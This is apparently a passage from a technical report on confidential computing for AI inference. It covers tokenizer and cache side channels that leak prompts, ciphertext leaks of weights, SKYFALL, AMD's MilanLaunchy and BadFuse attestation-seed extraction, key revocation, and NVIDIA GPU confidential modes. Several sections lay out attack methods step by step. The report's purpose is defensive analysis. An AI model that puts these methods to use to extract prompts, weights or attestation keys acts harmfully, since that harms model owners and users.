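An attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights. This is a modest requirement, because companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary. A service with a secret vocabulary would resist the attack as described.

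The attacker must also find the table in physical memory, where it occupied 2,175 pages for Llama 3.2. To find the page that held a given token, the researchers sent a prompt repeating that token about ten times, then one repeating it twice as often, then one with a different token. They looked for pages whose use doubled with the second prompt and stopped with the third. The search took about ten seconds per page and six hours in total. Its result stays valid until the program restarts. The accuracy figures assume that this search has succeeded.

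The test setup was simpler than a commercial service, where a busy server tokenizes many users' prompts on many cores at once. That would make the trace harder to interpret, but the experiment does not show how much harder. Running the model on a GPU in confidential mode would not prevent the leak, because tokenization usually runs on the main processor. Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel in November 2025, along with Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

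### Answers and response times

A model's answers can leak in much the same way, because software must turn the model's output tokens back into text. Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues (2026) recovered the output of locally run models by watching the processor's caches during this step, as described in *Detokenization Leaks*. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered both prompts and answers from cache activity. They used a spy program on the same computer, with less control than a hypervisor has.

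Prompts can leak to other users, too. Many services keep intermediate results from earlier prompts to respond faster when a new prompt begins with the same text. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) describes earlier work in which attackers reconstructed private prompts by timing a service's responses to detect when it had reused these results. Confidential computing does not prevent this, because the timing difference comes from software in the CVM working as intended. The service could stop sharing the results between users, but it would then have to repeat the calculations.

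### Weights and ciphertext patterns

Running a model mostly involves multiplying by weights in an order that does not depend on their values. Traces of page and cache accesses can therefore reveal a model's architecture but little about its weights. Hornetz and colleagues cite DeepCache, a 2024 attack that recovered a neural network's architecture from its cache use.

To recover weights, an attacker needs a leak that depends on the values in memory, and deterministic encryption provides one. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft (2024) as an attack that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels. The ciphertext of the weights reveals little because it stays the same while a model runs. The ciphertext of results computed from the weights can reveal more, because the program keeps overwriting those results.

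An example with two weights shows how those results can reveal the weights. Suppose part of a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and writes 0 if the total is negative. An attacker who can choose the inputs sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to −t, so the total is w₁ − t·w₂. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the program writes 0.4 when t is 1 and 0.2 when t is 2. From t = 3 upward it writes 0, so the ciphertext stops changing. The attacker can't read these values but can tell from where the changes stop that w₁ is three times w₂. A large model has billions of weights in many layers, which makes the task much harder.

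Zen 5's ciphertext hiding and TDX's fixed pattern stop the hypervisor from comparing ciphertexts, but an attacker with an interposer can still do so. *StackWarp* (2026) plays down ciphertext and cache attacks on SEV-SNP because they "only impact confidentiality" and the customer's software can counter them. But confidentiality is the main protection customers want for prompts and weights.

### SKYFALL

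SKYFALL, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, lets a hypervisor read data that a CVM has left in an AMD processor's cache. Unlike the cache attacks above, it reveals values as well as addresses.

The attack exploits a shortcut in the L1 data cache, the small cache closest to each core. Data from a given address can be in one of several slots. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor sometimes briefly uses the wrong data before discarding the result. An attacker can infer that data from small differences in timing. AMD disclosed a group of such flaws, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025.

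*SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for memory internal to the chip. A hypervisor can therefore pick an address of its own whose hash matches that of data it isn't allowed to read. It gets a CVM's data into the cache by making the CVM fail to start. According to The Hacker News, the processor has already cached part of the CVM's saved state by then and skips the usual cleanup.

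The researchers recovered a CVM's saved registers and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use SEV-Step to stop at the same point. SKYFALL can also read a CVM's memory to a limited extent.

AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671. The same technique exposes decrypted microcode (the processor's internal instructions) and the protected memory of System Management Mode, which low-level firmware uses. AMD's corrected microcode is dated August 12, 2026, but the company planned to send the firmware package to server makers only in November. The attack became public that month, so many servers were probably still unpatched.

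### A short prompt and a large model

A short prompt is at most a few kilobytes of text, and a single good trace of the tokenizer can reveal most of it. Page faults and caches are therefore the most serious of these side channels for users.

The same methods are far too slow to copy a large model's weights. Even if an attacker could learn eight bytes of weights at every step, with each step taking 3.7 milliseconds, copying 400 GB would take 50 billion steps, or nearly six years.

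These attacks, like those on the memory bus, threaten the key that decrypts the weights more than the weights themselves. The key is typically 32 bytes long, and the operator already stores the encrypted weights. An attack like SKYFALL could never leak the whole model, but it can expose a key this short. The CVM can reduce the risk by erasing the key as soon as it has loaded the weights. But the operator can restart the CVM at will, and each restart brings the key back into the machine.

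### Defences and their cost

Intel and AMD both expect customers to deal with the TDXRay leak in their own software. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that code following Intel's guidelines can prevent the leak. AMD's *TDXRay* calls the techniques out of scope for SEV-SNP and recommends constant-time code.

For the tokenizer, the customer could use a data-oblivious map, a table whose pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on which word the program looks up. Hornetz and colleagues tested one with Llama 3.2's full vocabulary. Lookups were 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, a small fraction of the time the model needs to answer a short prompt. The map requires a fixed maximum length for its entries. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 of the 128,256 tokens, but these made up 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text.

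The vendors are right that software can fix this leak with tolerable overhead. But the customer has to find every lookup that depends on private data, including those that turn the answer back into text and those in third-party libraries. Intel could also add a TDX setting that lets a CVM refuse page blocking, since many CVMs never need to move between servers. Constant-time code also doesn't defend against SKYFALL, which reads values directly.

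Customers can make the attack harder without rewriting any code by regularly restarting the tokenizer, which forces the attacker to search for the table again. The researchers' search took six hours, but they describe faster methods. Customers could also detect the search, because it slowed the model about tenfold and software in the CVM could watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses.

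Dedicated servers keep out other customers' spy programs. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* argues that most of the known weaknesses come from sharing hardware with other tenants, and recommends dedicated resources for workloads that don't need to share. The extra cost may be small for a large model, which can fill a whole server by itself. But a dedicated server still runs the provider's hypervisor, so it does not stop TDXRay or SKYFALL.

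Turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, has the same limitation. In idw's *StackWarp* (2026), one of the researchers behind that attack advises operators to disable it temporarily for CVMs with especially high integrity requirements. This reduces the server's processing capacity. TDXRay works without hyperthreading because the hypervisor can check the cache on the same core just after interrupting the CVM.

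Vendor patches are the main remedy for SKYFALL and similar flaws, but they can disrupt a service. In November 2026 Google Cloud told customers how to protect virtual machines on Zen 5 servers from three Transient Scheduler Attacks. AMD had earlier said that Zen 5 was not vulnerable to two of them. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), customers must install a patched operating system and then stop and start each machine, because a reboot is not enough. AMD warns that the fix may also reduce performance. Each time a CVM running a large model restarts this way, it must be attested again, receive the weight key again and reload hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

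## How attestation keys are protected and lost

Someone who can sign valid attestation reports can obtain a model's weight key without breaking into a CVM. Intel and AMD derive their signing keys from a secret inside each chip and tie each key to a firmware version, so an attacker who exploits old firmware can't pass the machine off as up to date. In May 2026 two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an attack that defeats this protection on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They extracted the secret with software alone and could then sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

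### Intel's chain of keys

Every Intel processor that supports SGX or TDX contains its own secret, the Root Provisioning Key. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation*, Intel keeps a copy of each one to support attestation. Software can't read the secret and can only ask the processor for keys derived from it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how a TDX machine gets from there to a signed report:

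1. Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave asks the processor for a provisioning key. The processor derives this key from the chip secret and the versions of its security components, so a security update changes the key.
2. A second Intel program, the quoting enclave, creates an attestation key and gives the first program a hash of the public half.
3. The Provisioning Certification Enclave checks that the hash came from a genuine quoting enclave on the same machine, then signs it with the provisioning key.
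4. When a CVM requests a report, the quoting enclave signs it with the attestation key.

A chain of certificates links each provisioning key to Intel. Intel (2020) specifies a root certificate valid until the end of 2049. The root authenticates an intermediate certificate, which authenticates one machine's provisioning key at one version level for about seven years. The TEE.fail researchers stole a key of this kind.

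### AMD's versioned key

AMD's chain is shorter because the security processor signs reports itself, using the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The processor derives this key from a 256-bit root seed stored in the chip's fuses, tiny components that an electrical pulse permanently changes from 0 to 1.

On AMD's earlier SEV chips, the signing key never changed, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and sign reports that claimed the latest version.

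SEV-SNP prevents this with a chain of hashes, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The BootROM, permanent code built into the chip, hashes the root seed repeatedly and passes only the result to the firmware. The higher the firmware's version number, the fewer times the BootROM hashes the seed. Real version numbers go up to 255, but the example below stops at 5. R is the root seed and H is the hash function.

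| Firmware version | Value it receives | Versions it can sign for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | R | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | H(R) | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | H(H(R)) | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | H(H(H(R))) | 0 to 2 |

Suppose version 2 has a flaw and AMD fixes it in version 3. An attacker can reinstall version 2 and steal H(H(H(R))). Hashing this once more gives the value for version 1. To claim version 3, the attacker needs H(H(R)), but would have to reverse the hash to get it from the stolen value. A customer who requires version 3 or later is therefore safe from this attacker. But an attacker who obtains R can compute every row of the table, and updates no longer help, because the values for future versions also come from R.

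The real chain repeats this process for the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, and each stage starts from the previous stage's output.

AMD deliberately lets new firmware compute the keys of older versions. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's certificate service needs time to make new certificates available after an update, so a machine can run the new firmware and keep signing with the old version's key. An attestation report therefore gives both the running version and the signing key's version, and customers should set their minimum for the signing key's version. The report also gives the version that was running when the CVM started and the lowest version the machine can return to. The hypervisor raises that limit with a command described in the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, and the operator decides when to do so.

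Cloud providers that don't want reports to identify individual chips can sign them with a different key, the VLEK, which comes from a seed that AMD keeps for each provider. Shen and Qin say that the VCEK secures the delivery of this key to the machine, so the VLEK depends on the VCEK's security. A stolen VLEK might be harder to trace, because its certificate doesn't name a chip.

### What a verifier checks

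The verifier, such as a key-release service, works down from the vendor's root certificate to the report.

| Link | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's root certificate | Matches a copy the verifier already holds | The same, with a separate root for most chip generations |
| Certificate for the machine's key | Has valid signatures and dates, and is not on a revocation list | The same; its chip identifier and versions also match the report |
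| Key that signs reports | The provisioning key has signed a hash of the attestation key | The certificate already covers the VCEK |
| Signature on the report | Matches the attestation key | Matches the VCEK |
| Firmware version | Meets Intel's signed list of current versions | Meets the customer's own minimum |
| Contents of the report | Approved measurement, debug mode off, expected public key or random number | The same |

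The verifier needs to keep its own copy of the root certificate because, if it fetched one each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. The verifier also chooses a new random number for each report, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. These checks can't detect a report signed with a stolen key, or one like DDRop's, in which a genuine key signs a false measurement.

### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

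Shen and Qin's attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips to support SEV-SNP, has two stages. MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the security processor, and BadFuse then uses that access to recover the root seed.

MilanLaunchy exploits the way Milan loads encrypted firmware. The BootROM checks AMD's signature on the encrypted file, then decrypts it using a key stored in the motherboard's flash memory. The signature doesn't cover this key. A separate check does, but it relies on a secret shared by every Milan chip, so anyone who extracts the secret from one chip can defeat the check on all of them.

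If an attacker substitutes another decryption key, the signature remains valid but the firmware decrypts to meaningless bytes. Shen and Qin searched for a key that turned the first four bytes into an instruction to jump elsewhere in memory. The search takes around 2³² attempts, or a few minutes. Controlling the next four bytes too would take an infeasible 2⁶⁴ attempts, but one jump is enough because it leads to the attacker's own code, left in the security processor's memory by an earlier failed loading attempt.

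AMD disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021 without technical details. AMD could not change the BootROM, and Milan does not stop an operator from reinstalling an old boot loader, so the company stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the boot loader's version number. This works against an attacker who uses only MilanLaunchy. The attacker can still run code by reinstalling the old firmware, but receives only the value for the lowest version and can't use it to compute the values for higher versions.

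BadFuse bypasses the chain. After the BootROM reads the root seed from the fuses, it blocks further reads of them until the next power cycle, but it doesn't block writes. BadFuse exploits this in two ways.

One attack replaces the public key that the chip uses to recognise AMD's firmware. Milan has an undocumented set of fuses for a custom key, and the attacker can write to these too. The chip then accepts firmware signed by the attacker. The attacker labels this firmware version 255, so the BootROM gives it the value for the highest version, which is as useful as the root seed.

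The other way recovers the seed one bit at a time. The attacker sets a fuse to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether its VCEK has changed. The VCEK changes only if the fuse was 0, because setting it to 1 then changes the seed. Recovering all 256 bits takes 256 restarts. By the end every fuse in the seed is 1, so the chip should no longer produce reports that match AMD's certificates, but the attacker can still produce them on any computer using the original seed.

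Shen and Qin tested the attack on an EPYC 7413 in a Tyan server motherboard. They installed the altered firmware through the baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely, and the machine still started Linux normally. A rogue administrator with access to that controller could therefore steal the seed without entering the server hall, which requires less access than TEE.fail does. The researchers have published the code for the whole attack.

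### Which AMD generations are affected

MilanLaunchy doesn't work on AMD's older Zen 1 design, where the signature covers the decrypted firmware. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the signature covers the encrypted file, as it does on Milan, but these generations also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, so the first stage of the attack as published doesn't work on them.

The second stage is less certain. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan and don't establish whether later chips block writes to the seed's fuses. An attacker would first need another way to run code on the security processor. BreakFAST may provide one, according to AMD's description of the flaw. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another possible route, which requires physical access and affects chips from Milan to Zen 5. AMD released fixes for its main server chips in November and December 2025.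 Without a gap like BadFuse, either route should expose only the keys for the firmware version under attack and earlier versions.

### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on January 6, 2026. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on May 12, AMD calls it "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021" and says it is not possible on modern firmware. But a malicious operator can reinstall the old firmware, so this gives a CVM's owner little assurance.

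The researchers reported BadFuse on April 8. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw already disclosed. AMD's reply overlooks that BadFuse undermines its 2021 remedy. That remedy relied on customers rejecting reports from old firmware, but someone with the root seed can sign a report for whatever version the customer requires.

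The researchers suggest blocking writes to the seed's fuses and removing the custom-key feature. Milan also has an error check for the seed that would make tampering harder, but it is switched off. Another option is to derive the VCEK from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware gets the wrong key. After an update, the machine could then no longer sign with an older version's key. Much of this would require new chips.

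A customer can refuse Milan altogether. Milan has its own root certificate, so a stolen Milan seed can't produce a report that leads back to the root for a newer generation. This is the safest choice for valuable model weights, but it excludes every honest operator who still uses Milan.

### The microcode signature flaw

Google researchers disclosed a different weakness, now known as EntrySign, in 2025. AMD's processors are meant to accept only microcode updates signed by AMD, but the signature check was faulty. AMD says an attacker with local administrator rights could load malicious microcode and compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a CVM. The flaw affected four generations of server chips, from Zen 1 to Zen 4. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* identifies it as CVE-2024-56161 and gives its severity as 7.2 out of 10.

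Microcode runs on the same processor cores as the CVM, so this attacker doesn't need an attestation key to reach the customer's data. AMD fixed the flaw with a microcode update. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* reports that some machines also need new SEV firmware before attestation properly supports the fix. Customers can then require the corrected version. On Milan, however, an operator who has used BadFuse could leave the flaw unpatched and sign a report falsely showing the fix as installed.

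### What the holder of a stolen key can claim

A stolen key lets its holder impersonate a particular chip from any computer.

| Stolen key | What its holder can claim | How long it remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Intel provisioning key | Any SGX or TDX report from that machine at that version level | Up to about seven years, unless Intel revokes it or customers require a newer version |
| AMD VCEK | Any SEV-SNP report from that chip at that version | Up to seven years after AMD issues the certificate, unless customers require a newer version |
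| AMD root seed | Any SEV-SNP report from that chip at any version | Up to seven years after AMD issues the last certificate for that chip |
| Vendor's root key | Reports from any chip it covers, including invented ones | AMD's certificates last 25 years and Intel's lasts until the end of 2049 |

The times for AMD follow from how it issues certificates. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) says that AMD generates each certificate on request and makes it valid for seven years from that day. A thief could therefore keep renewing one. It also says that customers can fetch certificates for unreleased firmware, to make updates smoother, but elsewhere it lists such a request as an error. If AMD does issue them, the holder of a root seed can also prepare reports for future firmware versions.

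### Revoking a stolen key

A vendor can revoke the certificate for a stolen key if it learns of the theft. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced false reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told customers to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. It warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot used a saved copy of the old list and would keep accepting the false reports. Any other verifier that relies on an outdated list will also accept them.

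A stolen key may never appear on the revocation list if the thief uses it quietly. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, a user named Elod pointed out that someone could extract a key months or years before a company installs the processor, for example from a chip later sold second-hand. Inspecting and locking the server afterwards would not make that key secret again.

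AMD also publishes revocation lists, and Asad and colleagues advise customers to check them for a revoked VCEK. But standard lists identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so such a list seems unable to single out one chip. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a chip whose seed is known to be stolen, but a thief could keep using a certificate issued earlier.

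### Raising the required version

TCB recovery is Intel's process for raising the firmware version that attestation requires. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists TCB recoveries in May 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. The February recovery fixed TDX flaws that allowed reads and writes outside the intended memory.

Intel releases updated reference data on the day it discloses a flaw, but by default a verifier receives data from a year earlier. To get the new data, it has to request the "early" version or specify the round by number. Under the default, a machine without the February 2026 fixes can still count as up to date until February 10, 2027. The delay gives operators time to install updates, but a customer guarding model weights should choose the early data.

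Old Intel chips eventually fail attestation. Intel first ends general updates for a chip, though it may offer more for a fee. When servicing ends completely, Intel stops assessing the chip for flaws. According to Intel, the chip gets no positive attestation results from the next recovery round onward, at least from verifiers that use the newest data. This is a safe way to fail, but customers have to move their workloads to newer machines.

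On AMD's chips, version numbers don't always show whether a fix is present. When AMD patched the physical route to its security processor, it left the boot loader's version number unchanged on Milan chips. To confirm the fix there, a customer has to check a separate bit in the attestation report.

### Quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the attestation signatures of both AMD and Intel. AMD uses RSA with 4,096-bit keys for its root and intermediate certificates and ECDSA on the P-384 curve for the VCEK, while Intel uses ECDSA with 256-bit keys throughout. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a vendor's private root key from its public certificate and sign for chips that don't exist. Neither AMD's January 2025 specification nor Intel's from March 2020 gives a date for moving to post-quantum signatures, although both provide for root certificates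 that last decades.

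## Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Large language models run on accelerators, mostly NVIDIA GPUs, so the weights have to leave the CVM on the CPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts them on the way to the GPU, but inside the GPU they are plaintext. Their protection there depends on access controls and on memory that is hard to probe because it shares a package with the processor. On Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode slows well-configured inference by 1–3%. The previous generation, Hopper, leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. On both generations, only software in the CVM ties a GPU's attestation report to the machine that uses the GPU.

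### From the disk to the GPU's memory

NVIDIA publishes few details of its confidential computing design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*), Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how it works on the H100, a Hopper GPU. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers to observe the exchanges between the drivers and the GPU, then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. The table shows the route a block of weights takes.

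| Where the weights are | What protects them | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's disk | The model owner's encryption | The key-release service, until it approves the CVM |
| CVM's private memory | The CPU's memory encryption | The CPU's memory controller |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | A second layer of encryption, with a check for changes | NVIDIA's driver in the CVM, and the GPU |
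| GPU memory | Isolation only | Nobody; the weights are plaintext |

An H100 can't read the CVM's private memory. Software in the CVM therefore decrypts the weights with the model owner's key, re-encrypts them with a session key shared with the GPU, and puts the result in a staging buffer. The hypervisor can read this buffer but can't decrypt its contents. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe link, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way, encrypted with different keys.

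The operator has none of the session keys. The driver and the GPU derive them from a master secret that they agree on when the GPU starts in confidential mode. On an H100 they derive 44 keys, for different parts of the GPU, directions of data transfer and levels of privilege.

The encryption on this link is stronger than the encryption of the server's main memory. It includes a counter that increases with each transfer, so the same weights sent twice produce different ciphertexts, and the GPU rejects replayed ciphertexts. An interposer on the PCIe link would therefore reveal much less than one on the memory bus. But the weights and the session keys are in main memory before anything reaches the PCIe link, so an operator with an interposer would do better to attack them there. Software attacks on CVMs also matter here, because the CVM has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues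 therefore conclude that anyone who compromises the CVM also defeats the GPU's protection.

Inside the GPU, a firewall stops the host from reading the protected region and hides most control registers, which hold settings that administrators can normally read and change. Researchers tried to read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100 in confidential mode. 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do. When the GPU resets, it wipes its memory before the host regains access.

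### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA had encrypted the contents of the driver's commands to the GPU but not their metadata. The host can see where each command starts, how many pieces it has and which command is next, and can sometimes infer the type of command from this. By changing the markers for the next command, the host might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Larger transfers take measurably longer, so their timing reveals something about their size. The GPU's signal to the driver that it has finished wiping a piece of memory is also unprotected, so a host could tamper with it.

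The researchers did not report recovering weights or prompts through these gaps. However, they could not fully examine the path the weights take, because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, handles those transfers and its main components are closed-source. They could see CUDA fetch keys and call encryption functions but had to infer the rest, and they listed the path's security as unknown. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the information about commands as well.

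### Protection in the accelerator or a bridge to it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for bringing an accelerator into a confidential system. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. It isolates its memory, turns off debugging features, encrypts the data it sends and signs attestation reports. In the second, an ordinary accelerator becomes an extension of a TEE on the CPU.

An accelerator with its own TEE can receive the weights in two ways. The key-release service can send the weight key to the accelerator alone, so that the CPU only forwards data it can't read. Alternatively, a CVM on the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, as with NVIDIA's GPUs. If the key stayed in the accelerator, confidentiality would no longer depend on the CPU's security, but any work on private data, including tokenizing prompts, would have to move to the accelerator.

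Bridging a trusted execution environment (TEE) to an ordinary accelerator relies on the CPU or the hypervisor to ensure that only the TEE can reach the accelerator. Data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight". An ordinary accelerator also can't prove its identity, so the customer has to trust the operator about what is connected.

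| Design | Data on the link | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator alone decrypts the weights | Encrypted | The accelerator's maker and the software running on it |
| CVM re-encrypts the weights for the accelerator | Encrypted | The makers of the CPU and the accelerator, and all the software in the CVM |
| Bridge to an ordinary accelerator | Plaintext | The makers of both chips, whoever controls access to the accelerator, and the operator's physical security |

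Google and Amazon rent out accelerators they designed themselves, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each company both certifies its chips and runs the servers that contain them, whereas NVIDIA GPUs usually run in servers operated by a company other than NVIDIA. An attestation report from a TPU or Trainium chip would therefore depend on a key that the server's operator had certified.

Amazon's main assurance is its Nitro System, which it designed to give its own staff no access to customers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon includes this guarantee in its service terms and that a third party has verified the design, though outsiders generally find such controls hard to check. Restricting staff access is useful, but it doesn't encrypt the link to the accelerator or provide a signed report from it. Unless Google or Amazon documents those features for a particular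 chip, customers should assume they are getting a bridge to an ordinary accelerator.

### Links between GPUs in three generations

A model too large for one GPU has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's GPUs send these results over NVLink, a fast connection that usually runs through switches. The results are computed from the prompt and the weights, so an attacker who reads them may learn about both.

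Hopper at first allowed only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs and four switches in an H100 or H200 server to a single CVM. Attestation covers the switches too, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic. The respondent confirmed that this was possible, but suggested that decoding equipment might be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. Companies had made a similar argument about tapping the memory bus before researchers did it for less than $1,000.

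Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink, but the software to use it came later. An early release for the B200 allowed only one GPU per CVM and could not change the session keys while running. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with NVLink encryption. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, confirmed that eight B200s worked together.

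This doesn't extend to every Blackwell system. NVIDIA also sells racks that connect 72 Blackwell GPUs to its Grace CPUs, and it marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace. The GPU's confidential mode needs a CVM on the CPU, so these racks appear to lack the CPU half of the protection.

The current generation, Vera Rubin, is in full production and replaces the Grace CPU with Vera, which supports confidential computing. According to NVIDIA, a Vera Rubin rack forms a single TEE of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and encrypts all the links between them. Customers of a Hopper server trust both NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, whereas customers of this rack depend on NVIDIA for the CPUs, GPUs and switches.

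| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin rack (NVIDIA's description) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted |
| Link between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs protected together | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | Up to eight | 72 |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Sources conflict | Not among the encrypted parts listed |
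| Inference overhead | Main cost is in sending commands | 1–3% when well configured | "Near-native performance", with no figure |

Sources conflict on whether model weights are encrypted in Blackwell's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted there, but the two measured speed and took the security as given. Gu and colleagues, who studied the security directly, say that a GPU has to hold code and data as plaintext in its memory to process them. The encryption features NVIDIA lists for Vera Rubin cover only links. Until NVIDIA documents memory encryption, customers should assume that anyone who gains access to the memory of any of these GPUs can read the weights.

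### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Language model with 229 billion parameters, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Smaller model on one GPU, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Smaller model on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% |
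| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the delay in confidential mode comes from communication, as the GPU's arithmetic is no slower. Each command from the CPU to a single GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and a language model may need well over a hundred commands to produce one token. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the whole sequence in advance and submitting it as one command, a technique called a CUDA graph, reduced the slowdown to 4%.

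Training has more overhead because the GPUs exchange far more data over encrypted NVLink, and bundling commands does not help with that. Loading weights is also slower because a single CPU core encrypts the data for each GPU, at about 10 GB per second. A 400 GB model divided equally among eight GPUs would still need only about five seconds for this step.

NVIDIA reports that Blackwell with the protection on reaches up to 98% of unprotected inference performance, which matches the better results in the table. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or CVM startup time, so a service that restarts often would lose somewhat more. For a long-running inference service on Blackwell, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the protection off.

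### Tying the GPU's report to the CPU machine

NVIDIA writes a secret into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its attestation reports, so altered firmware should produce a different key. Shen and Qin suggested a similar design for AMD's processors after extracting a Milan chip's secret. Software in the CVM compares the GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA, checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificates, and only then allows the GPU to start work.

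A GPU's attestation report does not establish which computer the GPU is plugged into, as TEE.fail showed by borrowing a report from a GPU in another machine. A key-release service that checks the CPU's and GPU's reports separately could therefore accept a forged CPU report alongside a real one from an H100 in another machine, and send the key to the model weights to a computer with no protection.

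On an honest server, the CVM's software provides the missing connection by setting up the encrypted session with the same GPU whose report it checks. The customer's confidence in the GPU therefore depends on the CPU's report.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a "composite" attestation in which a program in the CVM collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends it to a key-release service. The service can pass the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking. The published steps compare the evidence with approved values, but none checks that the CPU and GPU are in the same server.

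One partial remedy is to put a hash of the CVM's public key in the GPU's report, in place of the random number that the verifier normally supplies. This would prevent an attacker from reusing a report that someone else requested. But an attacker who can request reports from a distant GPU can have it sign any value, including a hash of the attacker's own key.

Intel and AMD are developing a stronger connection called Trusted I/O. A trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU, checks its firmware and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. The hardware then encrypts the PCIe link, and the GPU can use the CVM's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell still supported only staging buffers as of NVIDIA's 590 driver, and Linux gained its first support for the necessary link encryption and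 device authentication in February 2026. NVIDIA lists the main Trusted I/O protocol, TDISP, among Vera Rubin's features.

Even Trusted I/O would not stop someone with a stolen CPU attestation key, because the CPU side checks the GPU and the attacker can falsely claim that the check happened. Sending the weight key only to the accelerator would be a better defence against this attack, because the attacker could forge CPU reports but still not decrypt the weights.

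### Memory inside the GPU's package

The memory in NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs is HBM, stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. It has no slot for an interposer, so devices like those used in TEE.fail and DDRop will not fit. An attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections between the chips. Gu and colleagues treat such an attack as out of scope and say it would carry a high risk of destroying the GPU.

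HBM is therefore much better protected than the server's main memory against a technician with a cheap device. But an attacker who managed to probe HBM would probably find the weights unencrypted. Main memory also remains exposed, even on Vera Rubin, where it still consists of removable modules. Whether an interposer would work there depends on how Vera encrypts its memory.

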